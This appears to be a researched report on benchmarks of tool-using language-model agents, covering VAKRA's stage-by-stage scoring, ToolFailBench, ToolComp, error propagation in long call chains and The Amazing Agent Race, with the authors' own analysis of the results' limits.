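| Subject | gpt-4o-mini | gpt-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Images and puzzles | +23.6 | +5.6 |
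| Maths and reasoning | +15.3 | +1.8 |
| Science | +6.8 | −0.3 |
| Medicine | +14.0 | +2.0 |
| GAIA (text) | +23.0 | +34.5 |

gpt-5-mini already answered most questions in the first four groups, so it had less to gain. On GAIA, both models did badly alone, and the stronger one gained more from the tools. The chemistry results follow the same pattern, with the largest gains going to the models best able to operate the simulator. A weak model may need a tool more but be worse at using it.

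Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, tested whether tools and collaboration can make up for a model's smaller size. In their system, a Qwen3-8B coordinator passes subtasks to helpers for web search, code and files. They compared this system with single Qwen3 models in January 2026. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions, and scores are percentages.

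| Setting | GAIA (165 questions) | GPQA (198) | AIME maths (60) | MuSiQue (200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, no tools | 4.8 | 44.9 | 18.3 | 4.0 |
| 8B, tools | 15.2 | 39.9 | 20.0 | 10.5 |
| 32B, no tools | 9.1 | 53.5 | 21.7 | 7.5 |
| 32B, tools | 20.6 | 47.0 | 28.3 | 8.0 |
| 32B, tools, with thinking | 23.0 | 60.1 | 45.0 | 15.0 |
| 8B team, coordinator thinking | 23.0 | 58.6 | 55.0 | 14.0 |

"Thinking" here means writing out reasoning before acting. Without thinking, both models scored higher with tools on GAIA but lower on GPQA, where the 8B model lost a net 10 questions and the 32B model a net 13.

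The 8B team matched the larger model on GAIA and solved six more AIME problems. But with thinking on, the team made no tool calls on AIME, so tools can't explain that lead. Teamwork wasn't enough by itself either, since without any thinking the team scored 12.7% on GAIA, less than a single 8B model with the same kinds of tool.

### How a tool spoils a right answer

Żywot and colleagues also read individual runs to see why tools lowered some scores. In one case, the model had the correct value of an identifier, but a search returned a wrong one. The agent used the search result and passed it to its code helper, which calculated a wrong answer from it.

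An agent can also lose a question when its tools return nothing. On an obscure historical question, every search failed and the agent gave no answer, although the model had answered correctly from memory without tools.

Search results can also be true but irrelevant. One of Pan and colleagues' questions comes with a map and concerns longwall mining, a method of extracting a seam along a long face. Without tools, Qwen3.5 correctly linked the method to a large area marked as mined for ironstone. With tools, it made five searches and reasoned that fireclay occurs with coal and that coal is often mined by longwall. Both facts were true, but they led the model away from the evidence on the map, and it chose the wrong option.

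Some runs fail because the agent can't tell that a tool is unavailable. The team of agents that Żywot and colleagues tested had no tool for watching videos. With thinking turned off, its coordinator requested one 15 times, until it ran out of turns. With thinking turned on, the coordinator noticed the problem and found the line of dialogue it needed with one web search.

### When to expect a gain

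In the paired table, a model given tools can lose only questions it got right without them and gain only questions it got wrong. Qwen3-8B solved about 8 of the 165 GAIA questions without tools, so it could lose at most about 8 and gain at most about 157. On Paturi and colleagues' easy questions, the six models together could lose at most 2,945 answers and gain at most 55. Tools should therefore help most when a model can't answer alone, which commonly happens for three reasons.

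- **The information is missing.** One MuSiQue question asks for the castle in the city where the performer of *Never Too Loud* was formed. Without tools, Qwen3-8B guessed the Tower of London. With search, it identified the band as Danko Jones, from Toronto, and answered Casa Loma. Its first three searches returned nothing, so it also had to keep trying.
- **The calculation is infeasible unaided.** The PHREEQC questions are a clear case, because the model would have to reproduce a chemical simulation in writing. GSM8K's short sums are the opposite case.
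- **The answer is in a file that the model must open.** One GAIA question asks whether a route can visit every green plot in a spreadsheet once and return to its start. Without tools, Qwen3-8B could only reply that it didn't have the data. With them, it read the grid and wrote code that gave the correct answer, no.

These conditions make a gain likely but don't guarantee it, as Gemini 3 Flash's unfinished chemistry runs show. When a model can already answer most of the questions, adding tools puts more correct answers at risk. Developers should then check for reversals over several runs in each condition before they rely on a higher average.

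## Scoring each stage of a tool call

Gemini 3 Flash's main problem with the chemistry simulator was finishing, but its low score alone couldn't show that. Some benchmarks can help identify such causes by checking the steps that lead to an answer: which tool the agent chose, what it sent to the tool and how it used the result.

### Tests of single calls

The simplest approach is to check only the call. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL; Patil, Mao et al., 2025) is best known for this. The model gets a request and a list of functions, and has to pick the right function and fill in its arguments. Patil and colleagues note that deciding when a call is valid is hard, which is one reason the field had no standard test.

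An overall BFCL score now covers more than single calls. Version 4 adds web search and memory, and according to LLM Reference's *BFCL* page, these agentic tasks make up 40% of the score and multi-turn conversations 30%. On October 26, 2026, the page listed 56 model variants with scores from 7.2 to 77.5, but its top entry didn't record which harness produced the score.

### How IBM built VAKRA

VAKRA, which IBM had introduced by mid-April 2026, follows an agent from its choice of tool to its final answer. It has over 8,000 working APIs (here, functions that look up or process data) in 62 domains such as airlines, restaurants and hockey (Naik, Murthi and colleagues, *VAKRA*, 2026). They all run locally on fixed databases, so the same call always returns the same result.

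The databases come from BIRD-SQL, a collection of human-written questions about real data, each paired with a query in the database language SQL that produces the answer. *Live API-Bench* (Elder, Murthi and colleagues, 2025) turned these queries into tool calls in three styles, which VAKRA also uses.

| Interface | What the tools do | Tools to choose from | Test questions | Average calls in the reference solution |
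|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLOT (compositional) | General operations, such as filtering, with many arguments | 9 | 1,397 | 3.89 |
| SEL (expanded) | Narrower operations, such as "select rows equal to", with few arguments | 26 | 549 | 4.11 |
| Endpoint | One function answers a whole question | 116 on average | 1,597 | 1.00 |

Two harder settings build on the endpoint APIs. The first has 869 multi-hop questions, and the second has 644 questions and adds collections of documents. Some of these questions come with a rule about sources, for example that the agent may use only documents for questions about software.

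IBM's *Introducing VAKRA* describes chains of 3 to 7 steps, but most test questions require fewer. The reference solutions average 2.04 calls in the multi-hop setting and 1.34 in the multi-source setting.

### One question, four possible runs

In an example from the SEL interface in IBM Research's *Inside VAKRA* (2026), the agent must find the football team with a build-up speed of 31, a dribbling score of 53 and a passing score of 32. The reference solution loads a table and keeps the rows with a speed of 31. It then filters those rows by dribbling and by passing, and gets the name of the remaining team, FC Barcelona.

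The evaluation has up to four steps:

1. The software re-executes every call the agent made, using the same database.
2. A program checks whether the results contain all the information in the reference results. If the comparison is unclear, perhaps because the formats differ, a language model (GPT-OSS-120B) decides.
3. If the run passes, the same model judges whether the tool results support the final answer and whether it agrees with the reference answer.
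4. If the question has a source rule, a program checks that the agent used no forbidden source.

The following invented runs show how this works for the football question.

| What the agent does | Result of re-executing its calls | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters by passing first, then speed and dribbling | FC Barcelona | FC Barcelona | Passes |
| Enters a speed of 13 | No team | No team found | Fails on an argument value |
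| Makes the right calls but misreads the result | FC Barcelona | Manchester City | Fails on the answer |
| Guesses without calling a tool | Nothing | FC Barcelona | Fails on tool choice |

A benchmark that checked only final answers would also pass the last run.

The public leaderboard may follow a slightly different procedure from the paper. According to the leaderboard page, IBM Research's *VAKRA*, the judge compares final answers when the tool results don't match exactly. A run with incomplete results might then pass, so leaderboard scores may not be comparable with the paper's.

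### Where GPT-5.5 goes wrong

Naik and colleagues assign each failed run to the first stage that went wrong. The table shows the percentage of GPT-5.5's runs that were still correct after each stage.

| Interface | Right tools | Also right argument names | Also right values | Correct, grounded answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint | 92.8 | 92.6 | 81.8 | 70.4 |
| SLOT | 86.6 | 83.3 | 64.1 | 50.0 |
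| SEL | 60.7 | 60.1 | 58.8 | 51.0 |

Fewer runs reach each later stage, so a fair comparison divides the loss at a stage by the number of runs that reached it:

conditional loss = (share before the stage − share after it) ÷ share before it.

For argument values on the endpoint APIs, this is (92.6 − 81.8) ÷ 92.6 = 11.7%. The other losses follow in the same way.

| Interface | Choosing tools | Naming arguments | Filling in values | Answering |
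|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint | 7.2% | 0.2% | 11.7% | 13.9% |
| SLOT | 13.4% | 3.8% | 23.0% | 22.0% |
| SEL | 39.3% | 1.0% | 2.2% | 13.3% |

On the endpoint APIs, GPT-5.5 lost the most points at the last stage, after it had made all the right calls. If only the calls had been scored, it would have got 81.8%, which is 11 percentage points above its full score.

SLOT and SEL have almost the same final score for different reasons. With SLOT, the agent picks a general filter and then must set the column, condition and value. With SEL, the agent makes much of that decision when it chooses a tool, so more of the errors occur at that step. Choosing the wrong tools accounts for 80% of GPT-5.5's failures on SEL. However, the two interfaces have different questions, which may explain some of the contrast.

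Conditional losses also help estimate how much an improvement would raise the score. If GPT-5.5 always chose the right SEL tools and its loss rate at later stages stayed the same, it would score 51.0 ÷ 60.7, or 84%. Adding the 39.3 points lost at tool choice to 51.0 would give 90.3%, which is too high because some of those runs would fail at a later stage. Even 84% may be optimistic, since questions that make tool choice difficult may be hard in other ways.

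Recording only the first error hides any later ones. In the human analysis for *ToolMATH* (2026), one run can have several labels, such as a wrong tool, faulty reasoning and a repeated call. Multiple labels can show which errors tend to occur together, but the shares of runs with each label no longer add up to 100%.

### Model rankings change with the interface

The table gives the final scores, in percent, of seven of the eleven models. Naik and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.7 on only a subset of VAKRA because of the cost, so the model has no overall score and no breakdown by stage.

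| Model | SLOT | SEL | Endpoint | Multi-hop | Multi-source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.0 | 51.0 | 70.4 | 52.4 | 26.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | – | – | 43.4 | 18.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39.0 | 38.6 | 60.3 | 36.9 | 16.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38.4 | 35.3 | 49.5 | 38.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 47.8 | 42.3 | 46.7 | 30.0 | 16.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 42.7 | 40.1 | 50.5 | 25.1 | 15.5 |
| Granite-4h-small | 26.1 | 28.1 | 50.0 | 26.2 | 12.4 |

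GPT-5.5 came first in every setting, but the order of the other models changed. Gemini 3 Flash beat Qwen3.5-397B by 13.6 points on the endpoint APIs and lost to it by 8.8 points on SLOT. Smaller differences may be noise. On the endpoint questions, seven of the ten models scored between 46% and 51%, and the standard error of a score near 50% is about 1.3 points.

The stage results help explain Qwen's low endpoint score. Qwen made fully correct calls on 71.4% of the questions, compared with 59.9% for GPT-OSS-120B, but failed to give an acceptable answer in 35% of those cases, compared with only 16% for GPT-OSS-120B. Improving Qwen's answers would therefore help more than improving its calls. But GPT-OSS-120B judged both models' answers and may have favoured its own style.

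Naik and colleagues conclude that failures come mostly from reasoning about language, such as matching names across sources, rather than from the mechanics of calling tools. This fits GPT-5.5 well, since it seldom got argument names wrong, but it fits some other models less well. On SLOT, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the right tools in 82.5% of cases but had both the right tools and the right argument names in only 51.8%, so it got argument names wrong in 37% of the cases where it had chosen the right tools. For Gemini 3 Flash, that figure was 31%. IBM Research points out that these tools have many parameters, many of them optional.

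All the models ran in the same simple ReAct harness, without a separate planner. This makes the comparison between them fairer, but another harness might reduce some of these errors. The harness may also affect the first stage directly. OpenAI's interface accepts at most 128 tools, and some domains have up to 328, so IBM's baseline agent can shorten the list by comparing tool descriptions with the question. If that filter drops the right tool, the model can't choose it.

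### Right calls, unsupported answers

Naik and colleagues divide failures at the last stage into two types. In an extraction error, the model misreads a tool result or cuts it short. In a hallucination, it adds information that neither the question nor the tool results support.

For GPT-5.5 on the endpoint APIs, 38.2% of these failures were extraction errors (about 4 in every 100 questions) and 61.8% were hallucinations (about 7 in every 100). On SLOT and SEL together, 95.5% were hallucinations. Most of these failures were hallucinations for all ten models on both kinds of interface. Extraction errors were more common on the endpoint APIs, perhaps because those return longer results.

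The judge's strict instructions may inflate the share of hallucinations. An answer counts as ungrounded if even one substantial claim lacks support, so an agent that correctly names FC Barcelona and adds a true fact about the club from memory could fail. This standard may be sensible for a business report, but a "hallucination" here isn't always a wrong answer. Naik and colleagues cite earlier research on model judges but don't report how often this judge agreed with people.

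### Passing results from one source to another

GPT-5.5's score fell from 70.4% on single endpoint calls to 52.4% on multi-hop questions. Every other model lost more than half its accuracy as the chains grew longer. The questions differ at each chain length, so the results don't show how much of the drop comes from length, including errors carried along the chain, and how much comes from harder questions.

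A more direct measure is how often an agent found the right value for its next call. GPT-5.5 found it on about 60% of 1,004 questions that drew on a single type of source. When the value had to come from a document and go into an API call, GPT-5.5 found it on 16 of 58 questions. Gemini 3 Flash did best on these, with 19. Even after finding the right passage, an agent may have to convert a name in it into the form the database expects.

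The number of calls doesn't explain the low multi-source scores, since the reference solutions in that setting are shorter than those in the multi-hop setting. Some agents didn't search. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, tended to answer from memory on questions that needed just one document search. IBM Research suspects this happened because most of the questions were about subjects with Wikipedia pages.

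Making more calls didn't guarantee a better score. On multi-hop questions, Gemini 3 Flash averaged 8.15 calls and GPT-5.5 averaged 5.19, but GPT-5.5 scored over 15 points higher. Llama 3.3 70B averaged only 1.13 calls, so it made too few for most questions that need two.

### Questions that a rule makes unanswerable

Of the multi-source questions, 244 have a source rule. Sometimes the rule forbids the only source that contains the answer. In one example, the agent is not allowed to use documents for questions about movies, so the reference answer is that no relevant tool is available.

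Nearly every model failed on these questions. GPT-OSS-120B did best, succeeding on 17.1%, followed by GPT-5.5 on 4.9% and Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash on 2.4% each. These percentages fit a set of 82 questions, which would mean 14 successes for GPT-OSS-120B, four for GPT-5.5 and two each for Opus and Gemini. Naik and colleagues suggest that Opus forces an answer where it should recognise that none is possible. That may be true, but a gap of two questions is too small to show that Opus is worse at this than GPT-5.5.

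Including a rule doesn't seem to make a question harder. GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% when the rule had no effect on the answer, compared with 31.9% on questions without a rule. The two groups contain different questions, so the rule itself may not have raised the score.

An agent can fail an unanswerable question by breaking its instructions and using the forbidden source, or by following them and making up an answer. The published scores don't separate these two failures. A model answering without tools has no sources to choose between, so its score can't show the first kind.

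### Are the questions sound?

Language models wrote the multi-hop questions by merging simpler ones, and another model checked them. Naik and colleagues then asked three people to rate 120 questions, 60 from each of the two harder settings, multi-hop and multi-source. The raters scored each question from 1 to 4 on qualities such as logical consistency and whether it gave enough information. Questions that averaged above 3 counted as high quality, and these made up 87% of the multi-hop sample and 96% of the multi-source sample.

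An average rating can hide a serious fault. Naik and colleagues report agreement on four scales for multi-hop questions. A question rated 4 on three scales and 1 on the other would average 3.25 and count as high quality, even if the 1 meant that nobody could answer it.

The raters also agreed no more than chance would predict on several scales. For the faithfulness of multi-hop questions, they gave the same rating 71.7% of the time, but their kappa was −0.088. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. It can be low when almost every question gets the top rating, so the raters weren't necessarily careless. Still, the check gives little evidence that they could reliably pick out the bad questions.

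BIRD-SQL may have introduced other errors. Elder and colleagues kept a question only if the new tool calls returned the same result as the original SQL. This confirms that the conversion worked but not that the SQL was right. Jin, Choi and colleagues found errors or ambiguities in 52.8% of a 498-question subset of BIRD (*Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, 2026). When they corrected a sample of 100 questions and retested 16 systems, one system rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to first.

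VAKRA draws on much more of BIRD than that subset, so the 52.8% doesn't apply to it directly. The effect of such errors probably also depends on the interface. For example, one faulty BIRD query uses enrolment figures that include kindergarten to answer a question about grades 1 to 12. An agent using an endpoint API could pass by calling the function written for that question, while an agent using SLOT could fail because it looked for a more accurate column.

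### Skipped tools and ignored results

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, July 2026) tested whether an agent calls tools it doesn't need and whether it relies on its memory instead of a tool's result, neither of which VAKRA measures directly. ToolFailBench's 1,000 tasks cover finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate.

In 750 tasks, the model has to call a tool, and the tool returns a value that differs from the one the model probably learned in training. For example, a stock-price tool might return $247.83 when the training data suggest about $180. If the model reports the price it learned, it has not used the tool's result. The other 250 tasks are control questions that need no tool, such as how dollar-cost averaging works.

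A set of fixed rules and two model judges labelled each run, and the majority decided. The table shows six of the 19 models. The first four columns of figures are percentages of the tasks that need a tool, and the last is a percentage of the control questions.

| Model | Used the tool correctly | Skipped it | Ignored the result | Invented details | Made an unneeded call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
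| Grok 4.3 | 86.3 | 11.8 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3 | 15.6 | 4.4 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 79.1 | 14.2 | 5.5 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.0 | 18.6 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.6 | 24.2 | 11.2 | 2.0 | 77.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.3 | 20.6 | 30.4 | 1.6 | 98.4 |

For every model except Llama 3.1 8B, skipping the tool was the most common failure on tasks that needed one. But the judges also counted a run as skipped if the model called the wrong tool or wrote a call that never ran. This may be why the Llama models were marked as skipping tools on more than a fifth of the tasks that needed them, even though they called tools on most of the questions that didn't.

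Apart from the two Llama models, every model made unneeded calls on at most 1.61% of the control questions and scored above 95% on them. These results look much better than those of the Gemini 2.5 models that Paturi and colleagues gave an unnecessary tool. The prompts may explain some of the difference, since Soni's prompt included an instruction to answer conceptual questions directly, while Paturi's had no guidance on when to use the tool.

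Soni's prompt also told models to treat the tool's result as the truth and never replace it with a remembered value. The low rates of ignored results therefore measure how well models follow that instruction, not whether they can judge when to trust a tool. An agent that always obeyed it would also repeat faulty results.

The same instruction and a fixed answer format may partly explain why models invented details so rarely here compared with VAKRA. Each task also needs only one call and a short answer.

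The rate of ignored results also varied by subject. Among the 17 models other than Llama, the median rate under the fixed rules alone was 12.24% in finance and 0.68% in cybersecurity. Soni suggests that models may rely on familiar share prices and company values instead of the tool's figures, but warns that the tasks in one subject may have more tempting wrong answers.

### Judging the steps themselves

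*ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 485 questions that each need a chain of calls to tools such as search, a calculator and Python. An older open model, FireFunction-V1, planned and then attempted each question. Annotators marked each step as correct or incorrect and rewrote the incorrect ones before the model continued. This produced 1,731 step labels and a full correct solution for every question.

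Sixteen models then took two tests. In the first, they answered the questions with tools. In the second, they chose between FireFunction's faulty steps and the human corrections. A tie in the second test earned half a point, so guessing would score about 50%.

| Model (2024) | Final answers correct | Score for choosing the better step |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 61.8% | 80.2% |
| GPT-4o (August) | 58.7% | 72.6% |
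| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.0% | 66.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 46.2% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.8% | 57.6% |

The two scores had a correlation of 0.63 across the models, so one accounts for about 40% of the variation in the other. Llama 3.1 405B was better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet at choosing steps but almost 12 points worse at answering, so a model can choose good steps without being able to carry out the task. Nath and colleagues note that the Llama models sometimes stopped early or wrote calls in the wrong format.

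The step scores also don't show where each model's own runs failed, because every model judged the same mistakes, which FireFunction had made. VAKRA is more useful for finding those failures, although it relies on a model judge, while ToolComp uses human labels.

Step labels can also help select good runs. Nath and colleagues trained two scoring models on labels from GPT-4o, one with labels for individual steps and the other with labels for whole runs. Each model then picked the best of 30 attempts by Llama 3.1 8B. The model trained on step labels picked a correct attempt 42.7% of the time, compared with 23.9% for the model trained on whole-run labels.

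The method of combining step scores mattered even more. With attempts from a fine-tuned Llama, ranking runs by their highest-scoring step gave 60.3% correct picks, compared with 23.7% when ranking them by their lowest-scoring step. A wrong step often didn't ruin a run because the agent noticed the mistake and recovered. VAKRA allows for this by checking whether the agent eventually obtained the information it needed, so a wasted call doesn't by itself make a run fail.

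## Long and branching chains of tool calls

The simplest way to predict how an agent will do on a long task is to assume that each tool call succeeds with the same probability p, regardless of what happened before it. All n calls then succeed with probability pⁿ, so small differences in p matter a great deal in long chains.

| Success per call | 5 calls | 10 calls | 20 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
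| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

The result depends on what counts as success. On *EmailBench* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, only four of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 1,170 calls failed, which would put p at 99.7%. The model completed a much smaller share of the tasks. A call can run without an error and still use the wrong filter or return incomplete data.

### Recovery and propagation

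The formula treats errors as final and independent of each other, and in practice they are often neither.

Agents sometimes notice and fix their mistakes, so pⁿ underestimates how often they succeed. If an agent gets 95% of calls right and repairs half of its errors, its effective success rate per call is 97.5%, and its chance of getting through 20 calls rises from 36% to 60%.

Propagation, by contrast, makes the formula too optimistic about later calls. The formula gives step 4 a 95% chance of being correct even after a mistake at step 3, but if step 4 uses the wrong value from step 3, it will probably go wrong too. If an error spoils every later call, the average number of correct calls in a ten-call chain falls from 9.5 to 7.6. The chance of a flawless chain is still 60%, because one error is enough to rule it out.

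### When the parts work but the whole doesn't

A model can also fail to combine two steps that it can do separately. It may know that John Boyne wrote *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* and that Boyne was born in 1971, yet give the wrong year when asked when the book's author was born. The compositionality gap measures how often this happens:

gap = questions with both hops right but the combined question wrong ÷ questions with both hops right.

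In 2022, Press and colleagues documented a "compositionality gap" in OpenAI's GPT-3 models. The gap is the share of multi-step questions a model gets wrong among those whose individual steps it can answer. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) measured it in newer models on four kinds of question, including authors' birth years and simple arithmetic. The gap shrank from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% in the largest. It was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, which reasons before it answers. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, reduced the gap less, from 41% to 31%.

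Most of these models had to answer immediately, whereas an agent normally sees each intermediate result written out. That should help, but the agent still has to pass each result to the right call.

### The same call after two histories

Naik and colleagues found that accuracy on VAKRA fell as chains grew longer, but the longer questions may also have been harder. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues, August 2026) avoided this problem by scoring the same steps in two conditions. The model either saw a correct history before each call or continued from its own earlier calls, including any mistakes.

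Their tasks are chains of one to eight calls to arithmetic tools. Each result becomes the input to the next call, and the model has to choose the next tool according to whether that number is odd or even. If p is the share of correct calls after a correct history and g is the share after the model's own history, the loss from propagation is

L = 1 − g ÷ p.

The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over all the steps in tasks of each length.

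| Steps in the task | After a correct history (p) | After its own history (g) | Loss (L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 0% |
| 2 | 69.2% | 59.2% | 14.5% |
| 4 | 60.0% | 36.5% | 39.1% |
| 6 | 57.2% | 17.9% | 68.6% |
| 8 | 54.3% | 17.4% | 68.0% |

The model was somewhat less accurate on longer tasks even with a correct history, but its own earlier mistakes lowered its accuracy far more. The accuracy of ALLaM-2-7B, another small model, also fell by 68% on six-step tasks.

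The three larger models made few errors, and Qwen3.6-27B made none in 298 steps. Short tasks can hide error propagation in such models. Llama 3.3 70B made seven errors on the four-step tasks, but six were at the last step, so they could not affect later calls. On six-step tasks it lost 19%, though this figure comes from only 12 tasks.

### A result fixed by the scoring rule

Noorain and colleagues also tried to estimate how much an earlier error lowers each model's later accuracy (severity) and how often the model gets back on track (recovery). They found that their scoring rule had already determined both.

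The rule compares each call with one fixed reference chain. The tools use hidden constants, so after a model passes on a wrong number, it cannot work out the numbers in the reference chain. None of the 869 calls made after an error matched the reference. Severity is therefore 1 (an error is always fatal) and recovery is 0, however good the model is at correcting itself. When the researchers fitted their statistical model anyway, it estimated severity at 0.92 and 0.73 for the two small models, and the usual checks did not reveal the problem.

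With severity at 1 and recovery at 0, the chance of reaching a step without an error is the product of the success rates at the steps before it, which is pⁿ with a separate p for each step. A benchmark that marks calls against a fixed chain can therefore seem to confirm the simple formula only because of how it marks them.

The solution was to give credit for a call that continues correctly from the value the model actually has. Suppose the next step is to double a number that should be 12, but the model has 14. Exact matching accepts only 24, while the new rule accepts 28. Under this rule, severity fell to 0.15 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.32 for ALLaM. Most of the loss had come from the models not having the correct values, rather than from their getting worse at making calls. The final answer is wrong under either rule, but this suggests that catching the first error would help more than making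 later calls more careful.

Those estimates have wide margins of error, and the models only had to copy a whole number from the previous turn. An earlier error might reduce accuracy more when the arguments are harder to construct.

### Losing track of values

Stronger models also do poorly when the chain is less obvious. *Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues, 2025) introduced FuncBenchGen, which generates new puzzles from functions with random names. The agent starts with a few known values and must calculate a target value, using the types of the functions' inputs and outputs to work out which ones fit together. A function that gets a wrong input returns a random number instead of an error message. The table shows success rates from September 2025.

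| Model | 5 required calls | 10 required calls | 20 required calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72.5% | 38.2% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.5% | 14.4% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0% | 2.2% | 0.2% |

Under the simple formula, GPT-5's score on the five-call puzzles corresponds to a success rate of 93.8% per call, which would give scores of 53% for ten calls and 28% for twenty. The actual scores are much lower. This is only a rough check, because each average covers both easy and hard puzzles.

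The formula also doesn't account for how the calls depend on one another. On puzzles with ten required calls, GPT-5 succeeded almost 90% of the time when nine of the functions fed directly into the last one, but less than 30% of the time when the longest chain had a depth of four to eight. Irrelevant functions also lowered scores, especially if they could accept values from the real chain.

The models almost never wrote a malformed call. Of GPT-5's faulty calls, 79.6% used a value it hadn't yet obtained, and 20.4% used a wrong value from an earlier step. In one run, GPT-5 got the value it needed in its fifth call, but its ninth call used the output of an irrelevant function instead.

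The researchers partly fixed this problem by making every function return a list of all the values found so far along with its result. Although the list contained nothing new, GPT-5's success rate on five-call puzzles with connected distractors rose from 62.5% to 81.3%. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 gained little or did slightly worse. Developers could add such a list to most harnesses, though real tools often return long documents, which would be harder to list than three-digit numbers.

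### Chains of ordinary questions

*ToolHop* (Ye, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses questions with more familiar content. To find the day of the week on which the English inventor of the Richard Hornsby & Sons oil engine was born, for example, the agent needs one tool to identify Herbert Akroyd Stuart, another to find his date of birth (28 January 1864), and a third to get the weekday, Thursday. The benchmark has 995 questions, each needing three to seven tools.

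In January 2025, GPT-4o had the best score when required to use tools, 49.0%, compared with 23.1% without them. Llama 3.1 70B did worse when it could choose whether to use tools, scoring 12.8% compared with 18.8% without them.

Calling errors explain only a small part of GPT-4o's wrong answers. It answered 51.0% of the questions wrongly but had a calling error on 9.5%, so it failed on at least 41% without one. Some of these failures may be due to the benchmark. GPT-4o helped to write the tools, and each tool had to return the right answer to one particular question, so a sensible call with different wording might not work.

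Newer models can skip some chains of tool calls. *ToolMATH* turns the steps of MATH solutions into tools, and accuracy generally fell as the number of dependent steps grew, but GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% to 99% with the right tools. GPT-5 called a tool on only 3.9% of the questions, so its score mostly shows that it can do the maths alone. Claude used tools on 65.6% of the questions and got 97.9% of those right, so its score is better evidence of skill with tools.

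### Finding the right page

Many benchmarks of chained tool calls supply the inputs in the question. In real research, an agent often has to find the inputs first, and a mistake at that stage can go unnoticed because every later call still runs without an error.

*The Amazing Agent Race* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026; a different team from Husky's) accidentally illustrates the danger with a question about the difference in elevation between the birthplaces of Apple's founders. The sample solution looks up San Francisco (16 metres) and Green Bay (177 metres) and subtracts to get 161. But Steve Wozniak was born in San Jose, and no founder of Apple was born in Green Bay, so the answer is wrong even though the map lookups and the subtraction are correct.

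Their benchmark, released in April 2026, has 1,400 puzzles. Each starts from a Wikipedia article and gives clues that don't name the pages or tools needed. The agent has to find facts, look up data such as elevation or rainfall, and combine the results into a single digit. In 800 puzzles the tool calls run in sequence, and in the other 600 they branch. In a branching puzzle, the agent may have to look up both the elevation of a place and the number of attractions nearby, then combine the two.

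Three measures track different parts of a run:

- **Finish-line accuracy** is the share of puzzles with the right final digit.
- **Pit-stop visit rate** is the share of the required Wikipedia pages that the agent opened.
- **Roadblock completion rate** is the share of the required tool chains for which the agent called every expected tool.

Each cell below gives the percentage for sequential puzzles, then for branching ones.

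| Harness and model | Right digit | Pages opened | Tool chains completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4 | 37.2 / 35.8 | 52.9 / 38.7 | 64.3 / 71.6 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4 | 37.1 / 31.7 | 60.3 / 43.0 | 65.7 / 68.0 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4-mini | 33.1 / 30.7 | 55.9 / 37.5 | 54.5 / 56.3 |
| mini-swe-agent, GPT-5.4 | 31.2 / 29.5 | 58.4 / 42.1 | 50.5 / 48.5 |
| mini-swe-agent, GPT-5.4-mini | 26.1 / 28.7 | 50.0 / 35.3 | 34.4 / 32.6 |

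The best score, 37.2%, is low, especially since random guessing would get 10%. Kim and colleagues report navigation errors in 27% to 52% of runs and tool errors in fewer than 17%. On one puzzle with 36 stops, GPT-5.4-mini called every expected type of tool but opened only one of the 14 required pages and used information from the wrong ones. A benchmark that supplied the inputs couldn't have revealed this failure.

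The researchers blame the simple structure of older benchmarks. In the six they analysed, 55% to 100% of tasks were straight chains, with averages of about two to five steps. But in their own benchmark, navigation errors for GPT-5.4-mini in Codex also rose from 5% on the shortest sequential puzzles to 52% on the longest. Agents can therefore get lost even in chains without branches, if the chains are long and the agents have to find the pages themselves.

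Much of the apparent effect of branching is also due to length, since the branching puzzles average 22 stops and the sequential ones 15. GPT-5.4 in Codex opened 55.5% of the required pages on medium branching puzzles, which average 15.4 stops. It opened 71.5% on sequential puzzles averaging 11.7 stops and 43.8% on those averaging 18.7, so 55.5% is about what one would expect on sequential puzzles as long as the medium branching ones.

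Branching may do more harm when the agent combines its results. When GPT-5.4 had opened at least 80% of the pages and completed at least 80% of the tool chains, it got the right digit on 50.3% of sequential puzzles but 31.7% of branching ones. The second figure covers only 60 puzzles.

### How much of the failure is navigation?

The error labels may overstate navigation problems and understate problems with tool use. A failed run counts as a navigation error if the agent opened fewer than half of the required pages, even if it also used the tools badly. Only the remaining failed runs can count as tool errors. The roadblock measure also checks which tools the agent called, but not whether it gave them the right inputs.

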